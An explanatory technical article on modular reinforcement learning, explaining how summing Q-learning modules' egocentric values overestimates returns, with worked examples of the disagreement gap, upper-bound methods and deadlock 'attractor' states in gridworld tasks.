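# Egocentric Overestimation in Modular Reinforcement Learning: When Each Value Module Assumes It Will Control Future Actions

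## Background: modules, an arbitrator, and two ways of learning values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most agents contain a single learner with a single reward. A designer can also build the agent from several modules, each of which learns about one part of the task from its own reward. An arbitrator then combines the modules' outputs and chooses the agent's action. Because the modules are all part of the same agent, that action affects every one of them.

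For every available action, each module reports an estimate of the reward that will follow if the agent takes it. That reward also depends on what the agent does afterwards. A common learning method calculates each module's estimates as if that module will choose every later action. But the arbitrator will choose them, and it has to take the other modules into account. When the modules favour different actions, their estimates are based on futures that cannot all happen, so the total is too high.

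### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, a description of its situation. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. The reward defines the agent's entire goal. *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom* (Kropotov, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a positive reward for reaching its destination and a large negative one for crashing.

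Later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ to the power k. A reward of 1 delayed by ten steps is worth about 0.35 now if γ is 0.9, but only about 0.001 if γ is 0.5. The return is the sum of all discounted rewards from a given moment on, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return.

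A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on.

An action's Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. Turning onto a mountain road is worth more if a careful driver drives the rest of the trip than if a reckless one does. The best policy is called the optimal policy, and an agent that knows the Q-values under it can act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

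### Why split a task into modules

The usual reason for using modules is the number of states. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a bunny that moves north, south, east or west on a 5 by 5 grid. The bunny has to find food and avoid a wolf. New food appears somewhere else after the bunny eats, and the bunny starts again in a new place if the wolf catches it.

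The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 squares, so a single learner that tracks all three positions has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 joint states. The task can instead be split between two modules, FindFood and AvoidWolf. FindFood tracks only the bunny and the food, and AvoidWolf tracks only the bunny and the wolf, so each module has 25 × 25 = 625 states. With four actions per state, the single learner has to estimate 62,500 Q-values, while the two modules together estimate 5,000.

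The gap widens quickly as objects are added. A second wolf would multiply the single learner's states by 25, to 390,625, whereas the modular agent would need one more module with 625 states. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) uses a maze game called Pac-Boy, which has 76 positions, 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts. The paper puts the number of joint states at about 10²⁸, far too many to store in a table. A module for one fruit tracks only the player's position and whether the fruit is still there, which gives 152 states.

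A second attraction is reuse. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to write FindFood once and combine it with an AvoidWolf that somebody else wrote, much as they combine software libraries. In modular reinforcement learning, all the modules run at once and every step the agent takes affects every module, whereas hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into successive stages that each last many steps. Simpkins and Isbell list applications of modular reinforcement learning in the scheduling of eye movements, robot control, maintenance planning in the petroleum industry and interactive storytelling.

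### Reward decomposition and the summing arbitrator

For the modules to add up to the original task, their rewards have to add up to the original reward. Reward decomposition means writing the agent's total reward as a sum with one term per module:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

In Simpkins and Isbell's version of the bunny world, FindFood receives 1.0 when the bunny eats and −0.1 on every other step, to represent growing hunger. AvoidWolf receives −1.0 when the bunny meets the wolf and 0.1 on every other step, for staying alive. If the total reward is the sum of these two, the bunny receives 0 on an uneventful step, 1.1 for eating without meeting the wolf, and −1.1 for meeting the wolf without eating. Laroche and colleagues also allow a weight on each module's term, but multiplying the module's reward by that weight has the same effect, so the plain sum is just as general.

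At each step every module supplies its Q-values for all the actions in the current state. The arbitrator adds them up, action by action, and picks the action with the largest total:

chosen action = the action a that maximises Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each module may use its own reduced version of the state. FindFood's version, for example, leaves out the wolf. The arbitrator's choices produce the overall behaviour, called the joint policy, which may differ from what any single module would have done.

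Summing Q-values takes into account how much better one action is than another for each module. A simpler design, in which each module votes for its highest-valued action and the arbitrator counts the votes, would lose this information. If FindFood votes for north and AvoidWolf votes for south, the vote is tied, even though going north might get the bunny killed and going south might only delay its next meal.

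The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so if all the modules use the same discount factor and evaluate the same policy, their Q-values for an action add up exactly to the whole agent's Q-value for that action. If FindFood evaluates one policy and AvoidWolf another, each Q-value may be correct for its own policy, but their sum is not guaranteed to be the value of any policy the agent could follow.

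### Q-learning and Sarsa on one transition

A module's learning rule determines which policy it evaluates. Q-learning and Sarsa, the two rules considered here, both work by small corrections. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The learner then moves its old estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target. The target is r plus the discounted value of some next action in s′, called the target action. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how far the estimate moves.

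In Q-learning the target action is the best one by the learner's own current values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. In Sarsa the target action is the one the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is now that particular action. The name Sarsa spells out the five things the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

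The two formulas look almost alike, so it helps to apply both to a single step, using made-up numbers. The bunny moves east, finds no food, meets no wolf, and arrives in a square with food directly to the north and the wolf just beyond it. Suppose the modules have the following values in this new state.

| Action | FindFood | AvoidWolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
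| East | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| West | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The arbitrator picks south. FindFood can now revise its value for the earlier move east. Say the old value was 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The reward for the move was −0.1, because the bunny did not eat.

If FindFood uses Q-learning, its target action is north, which has the highest value in its own column. The target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.80, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

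If FindFood uses Sarsa, its target action is south, because the bunny goes south. The target is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.47.

So the same experience raises the estimate under Q-learning and lowers it under the other rule, because Q-learning credits the move east with a meal that the bunny then walks away from. On this step, the two rules give different targets only for the module that the arbitrator overruled. For AvoidWolf, south is both the best action in its column and the action the bunny takes, so both rules give a target of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

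The standard names for the two kinds of rule come from this difference. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is actually following. Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns about one policy, here the learner's own best one, from the experience that another policy produces.

For an agent with only one learner, being off-policy is mostly a convenience. The agent has to try actions it does not currently rate highly to find out whether it has rated them wrongly, so a common recipe is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one now and then. Sarsa's values, unlike Q-learning's, include the reward lost to those random steps. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the classic guarantee that, with a table of values and suitably shrinking learning rates, Q-learning converges to the values of the optimal policy if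 the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Q-learning can also learn from old logs. Once learning is over, the agent can stop experimenting and take the highest-valued action every time, as Q-learning assumes it will.

In a modular agent, the assumption that a module will control future actions may never become true. As Simpkins and Isbell point out, a module does not control the policy the agent follows. Even after FindFood has finished learning and the random steps have stopped, the arbitrator will still turn the bunny south whenever the wolf is behind the food. If FindFood uses Q-learning, it will keep valuing the approach as if the bunny were about to eat.

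### Three lines of work and their vocabulary

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) is one of two papers from 2003 that set out the basic design. It describes an agent in which each module runs its own learning process and an arbitrator chooses the action with the highest summed Q-value. Its main result is that the agent reaches a globally optimal policy when its modules use Sarsa, but not when they use Q-learning.

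Sprague and Ballard arrived at much the same design in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). In their setting, each goal has its own decision process, but all the processes must share actions. Earlier methods solved each process separately and then merged the solutions. Sprague and Ballard object that policies that are optimal separately may do badly once merged. Their algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0), instead learns each module's values in the context of the whole task. GM stands for "greatest mass", the rule of picking the action with the largest summed value. Simpkins and Isbell, whose bunny world derives from this work, treat GM-Sarsa and Q-decomposition as equivalent.

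Fourteen years later, Laroche and colleagues returned to the question of what each module should assume about the agent's future actions. They compare a module to an adviser, who can answer as if he will control what happens next (egocentric planning), as if anything might happen next (agnostic planning), or by working out what the person asking will really do (empathic planning).

Papers use different terms for similar ideas. Russell and Zimdars use "subagents", Laroche and colleagues use "advisors" and an "aggregator", and other papers use "heads" or "components". From here on, "module" means any learner that has its own reward and reports a value for every action, and "arbitrator" means the part that combines those values and picks the action.

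## Why the sum of separately optimal values is too high

However much experience they get, modules that use Q-learning still base their values on later actions that the arbitrator will overrule. The arbitrator adds these egocentric values, and their equations show why the total is too high.

### A sum of maxima in place of a maximum of sums

Laroche and colleagues write down the equation that egocentric values satisfy once learning has finished. For module j it is

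Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) ]

where rⱼ is the module's own reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. E[ ] stands for the average over everything that chance decides, such as where the wolf moves. An equation like this, which expresses the value of an action through the values one step later, is a Bellman equation. Its solution is the highest return module j could get if it chose every action after this one. As an answer to that question, the value is correct.

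Now let T(s, a) be the total that the arbitrator calculates, Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a). Adding up the modules' equations, with Σ for a sum over all modules, gives

T(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) ]

The modules' rewards add up to the whole reward r, so that part is fine. The trouble is in the last term. The optimal values of the whole task, written Q⋆, satisfy

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

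Q⋆ is also a sum over modules, because it adds each module's return under the one policy that is best for the agent. The correct equation therefore adds the modules' values for each action, then takes the maximum over actions. The equation for T takes the maximum for each module separately, possibly at different actions, then adds the results. Laroche and colleagues describe this as an inversion of the maximum and the sum.

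The inversion can only push the total up. Take any single action b in the next state. No module values b more highly than it values its own favourite, so Qⱼ(s′, b) ≤ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) for every j. Adding these inequalities over the modules shows that the total for b is at most the sum of the separate maxima. Since b could be any action, this also holds for the action with the highest total:

Σ max Qⱼ(s′, a′) ≥ max Σ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

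(With Laroche and colleagues' weights, this holds as long as no weight is negative.)

This inequality concerns the modules' own values in one state. To compare T with the true optimum Q⋆, we can use the policy that is best for the agent as a whole. A module in full control could follow that policy, so its egocentric value is at least as high as its value under that policy. Summing over the modules gives T(s, a) ≥ Q⋆(s, a) for every state and action, with equality possible.

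### The disagreement gap

The size of the error depends on how much the modules disagree, and in what states. Define the disagreement gap of a state as

D(s) = Σ max Qⱼ(s, a) − max Σ Qⱼ(s, a)

The gap is the sum of each module's best value, minus the total value of the best single action. In the square with food to the north and the wolf behind it, FindFood's best value was 1.0 and AvoidWolf's was 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The best single action, south, had a total value of 1.1. If those were egocentric values, the gap in that square would be 0.4.

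The gap is zero when some action has the highest value in every module, and positive otherwise. It is measured in units of reward, so it is small when two modules rank different actions highest but each assigns those actions nearly equal values.

Laroche and colleagues stop at the inequality, but their equation for the total yields something more exact. By the definition of D, the sum of the separate maxima in the next state equals D(s′) plus the maximum of T. Substituting this into the equation for T gives

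T(s, a) = E[ r + γ D(s′) + γ max T(s′, a′) ]

This is the correct equation for Q⋆ with the reward r replaced by r + γ D(s′). When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a Bellman equation of this form has exactly one solution. So T, which is too high for the original task, gives the correct optimal values for a task that is identical except that the reward for an action is r plus γ times the expected disagreement gap of the next state.

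Each module learns from its own reward and its own maximum, whatever the arbitrator does. Once the modules have finished learning, D is a fixed number for each state, so using it here is not circular, even though it comes from the modules' values.

An arbitrator that picks the action with the highest T therefore acts optimally in the altered task, and the agent behaves as if it received extra reward for reaching states where its modules disagree.

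Some altered reward will always fit, because any estimate of a task's values is the optimal value function for some reward. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) point this out in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, drawing on earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. In this case the altered reward has a simple meaning, but a designer would be unlikely to choose it.

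The altered reward also shows how the error builds up over time. Suppose the agent takes action a and then follows the arbitrator's choices through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The total T(s, a) equals the return the agent will really get, plus the expected value of

γ D(s₁) + γ² D(s₂) + γ³ D(s₃) + …

If every later state had a gap of 0.4, this would come to 3.6 with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.4 with a discount factor of 0.5. The error is larger for far-sighted agents because they give more weight to the future, where the modules' plans conflict. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports that, for a related kind of value that includes a bonus for randomness, summed optimal values are exact when only one step remains and the error grows with the horizon.

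### Giving up 3 for 1.8

A small example shows how the error can change what the agent does. The agent has a goal module, which receives rewards for reaching things, and a guard module, which receives penalties for harm. The discount factor is 0.9. In state A, the agent can end the task with a reward of 3 for the goal module, or move to state B for no immediate reward. At B, it can "grab", which gives the goal module +12 and the guard module −10, or "retreat", which gives both modules 0. Either action ends the task.

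| State and action | Goal module | Guard module | Total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A: move to B | 10.8 | 0 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| B: grab | 12 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| B: retreat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At B the totals are correct, because nothing comes after the agent's choice there. The arbitrator picks grab, and the agent gets 12 − 10 = 2. From A, one step earlier, this is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so taking the 3 is better.

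Together, the modules overestimate the value of moving to B. The goal module's target action is grab, so it values the move at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The guard module's target action is retreat, so it values the move at 0.9 × 0 = 0. The total of 10.8 would be correct only if the agent could grab and retreat at the same time. Because 10.8 exceeds 3, the arbitrator selects the move to B, and the agent gives up 3 for an actual value of 1.8.

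The disagreement gap accounts for the whole difference. At B, the separate best values are 12 and 0, and the best single action totals 2, so D(B) = 12 + 0 − 2 = 10. The altered reward for moving to B is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Adding this to 1.8 gives 10.8.

The mistake appears at A, even though the modules' values at A alone show no conflict. The guard module assigns the same value to both actions, and the goal module assigns a higher value to moving.

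### Why a guard module reports no danger

The guard module's value for moving to B is 0, even though the agent is about to lose 10 there. The calculation assumes that the guard module will control the agent at B, where it would retreat and avoid the loss. At any distance from the danger, the module's egocentric value falls only for an action that makes the harm unavoidable, such as grabbing at B.

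Raising the penalty for grabbing would not stop the agent from moving to B. The guard module's best value at B stays at 0, so the move keeps its total of 10.8 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. A larger penalty only affects what the agent does once it reaches B, where the arbitrator retreats if the penalty exceeds 12. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 would thus lower the agent's return from 1.8 to 0, and the agent would still pass up the 3.

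The penalty also determines which module's value for B is wrong. With a penalty of 10, the arbitrator grabs, so the goal module's value is correct and the guard module's is 10 too high. With a penalty of 20, the arbitrator retreats, so the guard module's value is correct and the goal module's is 12 too high. The gap at B is the smaller of the two stakes, so it rises with the penalty up to 12 and then stays there.

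When outcomes are random, the guard module's estimate includes some of the risk of moving to B. Suppose retreating fails one time in ten, and failure gives the guard module a reward of −10. Its best value at B becomes −1, and its value for moving there becomes −0.9. This estimate covers the risk that remains if the agent does everything possible to avoid harm from B onward, but not the risk that comes from the agent's other goals.

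In some tasks that is good enough. Touching a ghost in Pac-Boy carries a penalty of 10, while a fruit is worth only 1, so near a ghost the agent nearly always steers away, as the ghost modules assume. Laroche and colleagues observed an egocentric player that stayed where it was until a ghost came too close, and then avoided it perfectly. The guard module's late reaction lowers the agent's return when other modules' values are large enough to outweigh it, or when the agent gives up something valuable to approach a prize it will then have to leave.

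### When the total is right, or wrong but harmless

The total for an action is exact if and only if one policy is best for every module from the next state on. If there is such a policy, the modules' values all describe that same policy. Conversely, the true optimum is the sum of the modules' returns under the agent's best policy, and no module's return can exceed its own optimum. The two sums can therefore be equal only if that one policy gives every module its best possible return.

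The total can be too high even if the modules agree in the next state. If the agent had to walk through a long passage to reach B, with no choices along the way, the gap would be zero at every step of the passage. The total for entering the passage would still be too high because of the conflict at B.

The arbitrator uses the totals only to rank actions, so errors in them affect the agent's behavior only if they change which action ranks first. For instance, if the task never ends and the gap is the same in every state, every total is too high by the same amount and the ranking is unaffected. But in a task that can end, the same constant gap acts as a reward for continuing, which may be very harmful.

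The altered reward puts a bound on how much real return the agent can lose. The arbitrator's policy maximises real return plus discounted disagreement gaps, so its real return can fall short of the best policy's by at most the difference between the discounted gaps along its own path and those along the best policy's path. In the example with A and B, the agent loses 1.2 and collects an extra 9 in gaps. If the two paths collect equal gaps, the agent loses nothing, however large the gaps are.

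The error is harmless in a corridor with two fruits. The agent stands in the middle, three steps from a fruit on each side. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own module, and the discount factor is again 0.9. A reward on the third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the modules' optimal values add up to 1.62. But the agent can't walk both ways at once. If it eats the left fruit on the third step, it reaches the right one six steps later, on the ninth. The true value is therefore 0.9² + 0.9⁸, or about 1.24.

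(Laroche and colleagues give general formulas for both quantities. They discount a fruit three steps away by 0.9³ instead of 0.9², so their formulas would make both figures a tenth smaller.)

The 1.62 is an estimate of the state's value, which an earlier state's targets would use. To choose an action, the arbitrator needs a total for each action. If the agent steps left, the left module still predicts reaching its fruit on the third step. The right fruit is now four steps away, so the right module predicts reaching it on the fifth step, worth 0.9⁴. If the agent stays put for a step, both modules predict reaching their fruit on the fourth step.

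| Action in the middle | Total of egocentric values | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Step left (or right) | 1.466 | 1.240 |
| Stay put | 1.458 | 1.116 |

All these totals are too high, but stepping towards a fruit has the highest value in both columns. By symmetry, it does not matter which fruit the agent goes to first. If it goes left, it crosses two squares before reaching the fruit, with gaps of about 0.139 and 0.125. After discounting, these add up to 0.226, exactly the difference between 1.466 and 1.240. Once the agent has eaten the first fruit, only one module has any reward left, so the gaps are zero from then on.

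Still, the correct action wins by a much smaller margin than it should. Stepping beats staying by 0.124 under the true values, but by only 0.008 under the egocentric totals. For two fruits at equal distances in a corridor, this margin stays positive whenever the discount factor is below 1, but a slight error in the learned values could easily reverse the order of the two actions. Adding a third fruit can reverse it even when the learned values are exact, causing a deadlock.

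The egocentric value is wrong here because it ignores the delay in reaching one fruit caused by going to another first. Ignoring this delay also makes the value simple to compute, since it depends only on the distance from the agent to each fruit. Finding the true value of a state with several fruits requires comparing all the orders in which the agent could visit them, and five fruits have 120 possible orders.

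In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018), Hunt, Barreto and colleagues found the same range of cases in a related setting. Their agents receive an extra reward for randomness in their choices, so they take good actions more often than bad ones instead of always taking the best. An earlier method by Haarnoja and colleagues combines two tasks that such an agent has already learned. It takes a weighted average of the tasks' optimal values. Hunt and colleagues call this "compositional optimism", because it assumes that the agent can achieve the best returns of both tasks at once.

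In a test on an 8 by 8 grid where every move is diagonal, the combined values worked well when one task rewarded going left and the other going up, since a move up and to the left served both. When the tasks rewarded left and right, the agent failed to commit to a direction.

A third pair of tasks, called "tricky", resembles the example with A and B. In the bottom left corner, each task has squares worth 1, but the two tasks' squares do not overlap. In the top right corner, the same squares are worth 0.75 in both tasks. With equal weights, the agent can get at most 0.5 per step in the bottom left and 0.75 in the top right, so it should go to the top right. The combined values performed poorly because each task's values are calculated as if the agent will collect the full 1 in the bottom left corner. The averaging method also failed on versions of this problem with simulated bodies, including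 a jointed arm and a four-legged "ant".

Hunt and colleagues also derive an exact correction. The true optimal values equal the combined values minus a term that accumulates, with discounting, the divergence between the two tasks' policies in future states. This term plays the same role as the sum of disagreement gaps above, and it is negligible if the policies are compatible. An agent that subtracted a learned estimate of it reached the top right corner on the tricky grid and did well on the simulated bodies. But the agent has to learn the correction as an additional function, and Hunt and colleagues say it becomes significantly harder to estimate for more than two tasks.

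### A different bias from the one that noise causes

Q-learning is known for another kind of overestimation, called maximization bias, which affects agents with only one learner. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* that it arises because the estimates are noisy during learning. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, which is often one that happens to be too high, and the update then passes the error back to earlier states.

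Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so on average it is 0.5 too high.

Double Q-learning reduces this bias by keeping two sets of estimates. One set selects the next action, and the other supplies its value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that the first set overestimates by chance is no more likely to be overestimated by the second, and the average in this example falls to 0. Nagarajan and colleagues tested neural-network versions that train both sets in full. These versions overestimated less than the usual one, Double DQN, and did better overall across 57 Atari games.

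None of this helps with A and B, because the modules' values there contain no noise. If the goal module kept two sets of estimates, both would select grab at B and value it at 12. The guard module's two sets would both select retreat and value it at 0. The total for moving to B would still be 10.8.

The maximization bias and the egocentric bias have similar algebra. With noise, the average of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the averages, and with modules, the sum of the maxima exceeds the maximum of the sums. But noise usually shrinks as data accumulates, and the maximization bias disappears wherever Q-learning converges to the true optimal values. The egocentric bias remains even with perfect estimates, because more data only brings each module's estimate closer to its egocentric value, and the sum of those values is too high.

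The overestimate can also escape the usual checks. Nagarajan and colleagues define overestimation in Q-learning as a value that exceeds the return the agent would get by acting greedily on its learned values. A fully trained egocentric module passes that test because it would earn exactly the return it predicts if it controlled the agent alone. A programmer who tested the goal and guard modules separately would find both accurate. They would have to compare the sum of the modules' values with the return the combined agent earns to notice the error.

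An agent can have both biases at once. Each module takes a maximum over its own noisy estimates, so the errors from noise add up across modules, on top of the disagreement gaps. Using double Q-learning in every module could reduce the errors from noise.

### Using the total as an upper bound

The sum of separately optimal values is never too low, so it can still be useful as an upper bound. *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* (Singh and Cohn, 1998) uses it this way for an agent that must do several tasks at once, having already learned to do each separately. If the agent could choose an action for each task independently, the optimal value of the combination would equal the sum of the separate optimal values. But an action in one task limits what the agent can do in the others, as when two jobs need the same machine, so the optimal combined value can be lower than the sum.

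Singh and Cohn use the sum as an upper bound and the largest of the separate optimal values as a lower bound. The agent could always give priority to the most valuable task, and the other tasks could not reduce the return because the method assumes that no reward is negative.

Their algorithm stores both bounds for each state of the combined task and tightens them by repeatedly recalculating them from the bounds of the states that can follow, considering only actions that the agent can take. If one action's upper bound falls below another's lower bound, the first action cannot be optimal, and the algorithm discards it permanently. Given enough time, the algorithm converges to the optimal policy.

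The 10.8 at A is harmless when used as an upper bound in this way. The upper bound for B starts at 12, so moving there is worth at most 10.8. Taking the 3 ends the task, so its value is exactly 3, and the algorithm keeps both actions for now. The next calculation at B compares grab, at 12 − 10 = 2, with retreat, at 0. This lowers the upper bound for B to 2 and the upper bound for moving there to 1.8. Since 1.8 is below 3, the algorithm can discard the move.

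However, the lower bound fails when the guard module's penalty is included. The largest separate value at B is 12, but the state is worth only 2. When rewards can be negative, a valid lower bound needs another source, such as the value of a complete stored policy under the whole reward.

Singh and Cohn tried the algorithm on a forerunner of the bunny world, with a predator in place of the wolf. To keep all the rewards non-negative, they gave the agent 0.5 for every step on which it avoided the predator, instead of penalizing it for being caught. Finding the optimal policy from scratch took nearly a million recalculations. Their algorithm, which started from solutions to the two separate tasks, found it four to five times faster. An agent that acted directly on the separate solutions by looking one step ahead, with no further calculation, collected well below the optimal reward.

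To achieve this saving, the algorithm has to store bounds for combined states, even though a modular design is meant to avoid handling so many of them. It also needs a model of how each task behaves. Singh and Cohn restrict the algorithm to combined states that the agent can reach through actions not yet ruled out. This helps most in scheduling, where jobs mostly move forward and many combinations never occur.

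More recent methods learn from experience instead. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (El Shar and Jiang, 2023) studies tasks made of independent subproblems that share a limit on the agent's actions. A single neural network learns values for each subproblem. Combining these values gives an upper bound on the optimal values of the whole task, and this bound guides the main learner. The version that stores values in a table converges to the optimal values. In experiments with up to 10 subproblems and 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible joint actions, the neural-network version converged faster than an ordinary deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table).

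When an update would push a value estimate outside its bounds during learning, Adamczyk and colleagues clip the estimate to the bound. They prove that learning with clipping still converges to the optimal values. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that agents learn composite tasks more efficiently when they use bounds derived from the solutions of simpler tasks. In all these methods, the agent keeps learning about the combined task, so a bound that starts far too high slows learning but does not determine the final policy.

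## Attractors and deadlock

An agent that acts on the sum of egocentric values never corrects that sum, so in some states it does nothing, no matter how long it has trained.

### Two goals and the option to wait

Laroche and colleagues demonstrate this with a very small task. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, take goal 1 for a reward of r₁, or take goal 2 for a reward of r₂. Taking either goal ends the episode. Each goal has its own module.

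Module 1 values taking goal 1 immediately at r₁, the most it can receive. If the agent stays for one step, goal 1 will still be available on the next, so module 1 values staying at γr₁. Taking goal 2 ends the episode with no reward for module 1, so it values that action at 0. Module 2's values mirror these. With both rewards equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the arbitrator receives the following values.

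| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The true value of staying is 0.9 because the agent could still take one goal a step later. The total is 1.8 because it counts both goals, so the arbitrator chooses to stay. On the next step the state and the totals are the same, so it stays again. The agent never earns any reward, and the whole 1.8 consists of the extra reward that the disagreement gap in effect adds for staying.

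The agent stays in place because staying has the second-highest value for both modules. It reduces each module's estimated return by only 0.1, for one step of delay, whereas taking goal 1 deprives module 2 of its entire reward of 1. The estimated loss from staying is small because each module assumes it will control the actions that follow. If this assumption is never corrected, the agent can stay in place indefinitely.

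Staying has the highest total whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂, so the rewards need not be equal. If goal 1 is worth 10 and goal 2 is worth 2, staying scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 10 for taking goal 1. If goal 2 were worth 1, staying would score 9.9 and the agent would take goal 1. Raising goal 2's reward from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the agent's return from 10 to 0.

Adding goals causes deadlock at lower discount factors. With n goals worth 1 each and a discount factor of γ, staying scores nγ and taking a goal still scores 1, so ten goals cause a deadlock whenever γ is above 0.1.

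Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change the agent's choice, since every total grows in proportion. A designer might instead try penalizing each step. Suppose every step carries a penalty c, including the step that takes a goal, and a third module tracks this penalty. That module does best by ending the episode immediately, so it values taking either goal at −c. It values staying at −c − γc, because its estimate also assumes that it will control the next step and end the episode then. With rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 1 − c for taking a goal and 1.8 − 1.9c for staying. The agent takes a goal only if c is above about 0.89, which is nearly the full reward for a goal. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent still stays, and its return falls from 0 to −1.

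Larger tasks can contain the same trap. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, describes an agent in the CliffWorld grid that pushes against a wall beside a treasure until time runs out. The agent doesn't take the treasure because that would end the episode, and its gold module still predicts reward from gold elsewhere.

### The definition of an attractor

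Laroche and colleagues call a state s an attractor if

max Σ Qⱼ(s, a) < γ Σ max Qⱼ(s, a)

where the Qⱼ are the modules' egocentric values and both maxima run over the actions available in s. The left side is the highest total that any single action gets. The right side adds up the modules' separate best values and discounts the sum by one step. It is the total that the arbitrator would calculate for losing a turn and remaining in s.

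The theorem follows almost directly. If we add an action to s that keeps the agent there and gives no reward, module j values it at γ times the value of its own best action in s, so the action's total value is the right side of the inequality. The arbitrator chooses this action over every other exactly when the right side is larger than the left. A state is therefore an attractor if and only if the egocentric agent would stay there if it had that option.

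The proof assumes that the new action leaves the modules' other values unchanged. This is true if no module's best value in s is negative. If a module can't avoid a loss, being able to stay raises its best value, and delaying the loss may be correct. In that case the inequality can hold even though nothing has gone wrong.

The definition also needs adjusting when the agent can already stay. The total for staying is then one of the totals on the left, and it equals the right side. The left side is never smaller than any of its totals, so the strict inequality fails, even in the two-goal example that the definition is meant to describe. Leaving staying out of the left side, so that only the other actions are compared with it, fixes this. In the two-goal example with rewards of 1, the comparison becomes 1 < 1.8. In the first version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues instead wrote "less than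 or equal to", which an available stay action can satisfy, but this also counts states where staying ties with a useful action.

### Fruits in a grid

In the two-goal example, taking one goal destroys the other. In navigation, walking to one fruit leaves the others where they are and only delays reaching them. Deadlock can then occur only with more than two directions.

Suppose the agent stands at a crossing with a fruit one step away in each of the four directions. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own module. The agent can move in the four directions or stay put. If it moves north, it eats the northern fruit for a reward of 1. The other three fruits are now two steps away, because the agent can't move diagonally, so their modules predict a reward on the third step, worth γ² each. The total is 1 + 3γ². If the agent stays, all four modules predict eating their fruit on the second step, for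 a total of 4γ. Staying wins if

4γ > 1 + 3γ², or equivalently (3γ − 1)(1 − γ) > 0

which is true for every discount factor between 1/3 and 1.

Laroche and colleagues also examine a state with three fruits and a wall on the fourth side, where the agent can stay put by bumping into the wall, without penalty in Pac-Boy. The same calculation gives 1 + 2γ² for eating a fruit and 3γ for hitting the wall, so the agent hits the wall indefinitely if the discount factor γ is above 1/2.

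| Fruits | Total for moving | Total for staying | At γ = 0.9 | Staying wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in a corridor | 1 + γ² | 2γ | 1.81 against 1.80 | Never |
| 3, beside a wall | 1 + 2γ² | 3γ | 2.62 against 2.70 | For γ between 1/2 and 1 |
| 4, at a crossing | 1 + 3γ² | 4γ | 3.43 against 3.60 | For γ between 1/3 and 1 |

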